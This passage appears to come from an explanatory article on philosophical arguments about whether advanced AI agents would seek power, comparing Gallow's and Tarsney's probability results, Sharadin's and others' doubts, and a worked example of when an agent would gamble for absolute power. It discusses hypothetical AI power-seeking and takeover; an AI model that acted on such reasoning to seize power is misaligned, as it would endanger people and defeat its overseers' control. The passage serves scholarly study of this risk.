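If we instead follow Gallow and give the outcomes after each act entirely separate desires, the probability is 0.51. The probability therefore ranges from 1 to 0.51, depending on whether the agent cares how an outcome comes about. Preferences about how an outcome comes about would be less likely to outweigh a larger gain in power, which supports Tarsney's view that power-seeking is more predictable when an agent could gain near-absolute power.

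The two philosophers also have different standards for what counts as worrying. Gallow asks whether catastrophe is the default outcome, and a modest bias doesn't show that. Tarsney says a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. Neither calculates such a probability for a real system, and Tarsney says he hasn't argued that real AI systems' goals will resemble random ones.

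Other philosophers consider the question unsettled. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that convergence arguments need an account of what it means to promote a goal, and doubts that existing accounts support the conclusions about danger. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne write that the exact force of these arguments "remains under investigation", and cite Gallow's results. Like Thorstad, they add that an agent, such as a state, can want power without wanting it enough to destroy everyone else.

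How much an agent will risk for power depends on its goal, even when the power is absolute. Suppose there are twenty possible outcomes, all equally likely if the agent does nothing. It can instead bid for absolute power, which would let it choose the outcome, but a failed bid leads to its worst outcome. An agent that values nineteen outcomes at 1 and one at 0 expects 0.95 from doing nothing, so it bids only if the chance of success exceeds 95%. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 expects only 0.05, so it bids if the chance exceeds 5%. Both would take absolute power if there were no risk of failure.
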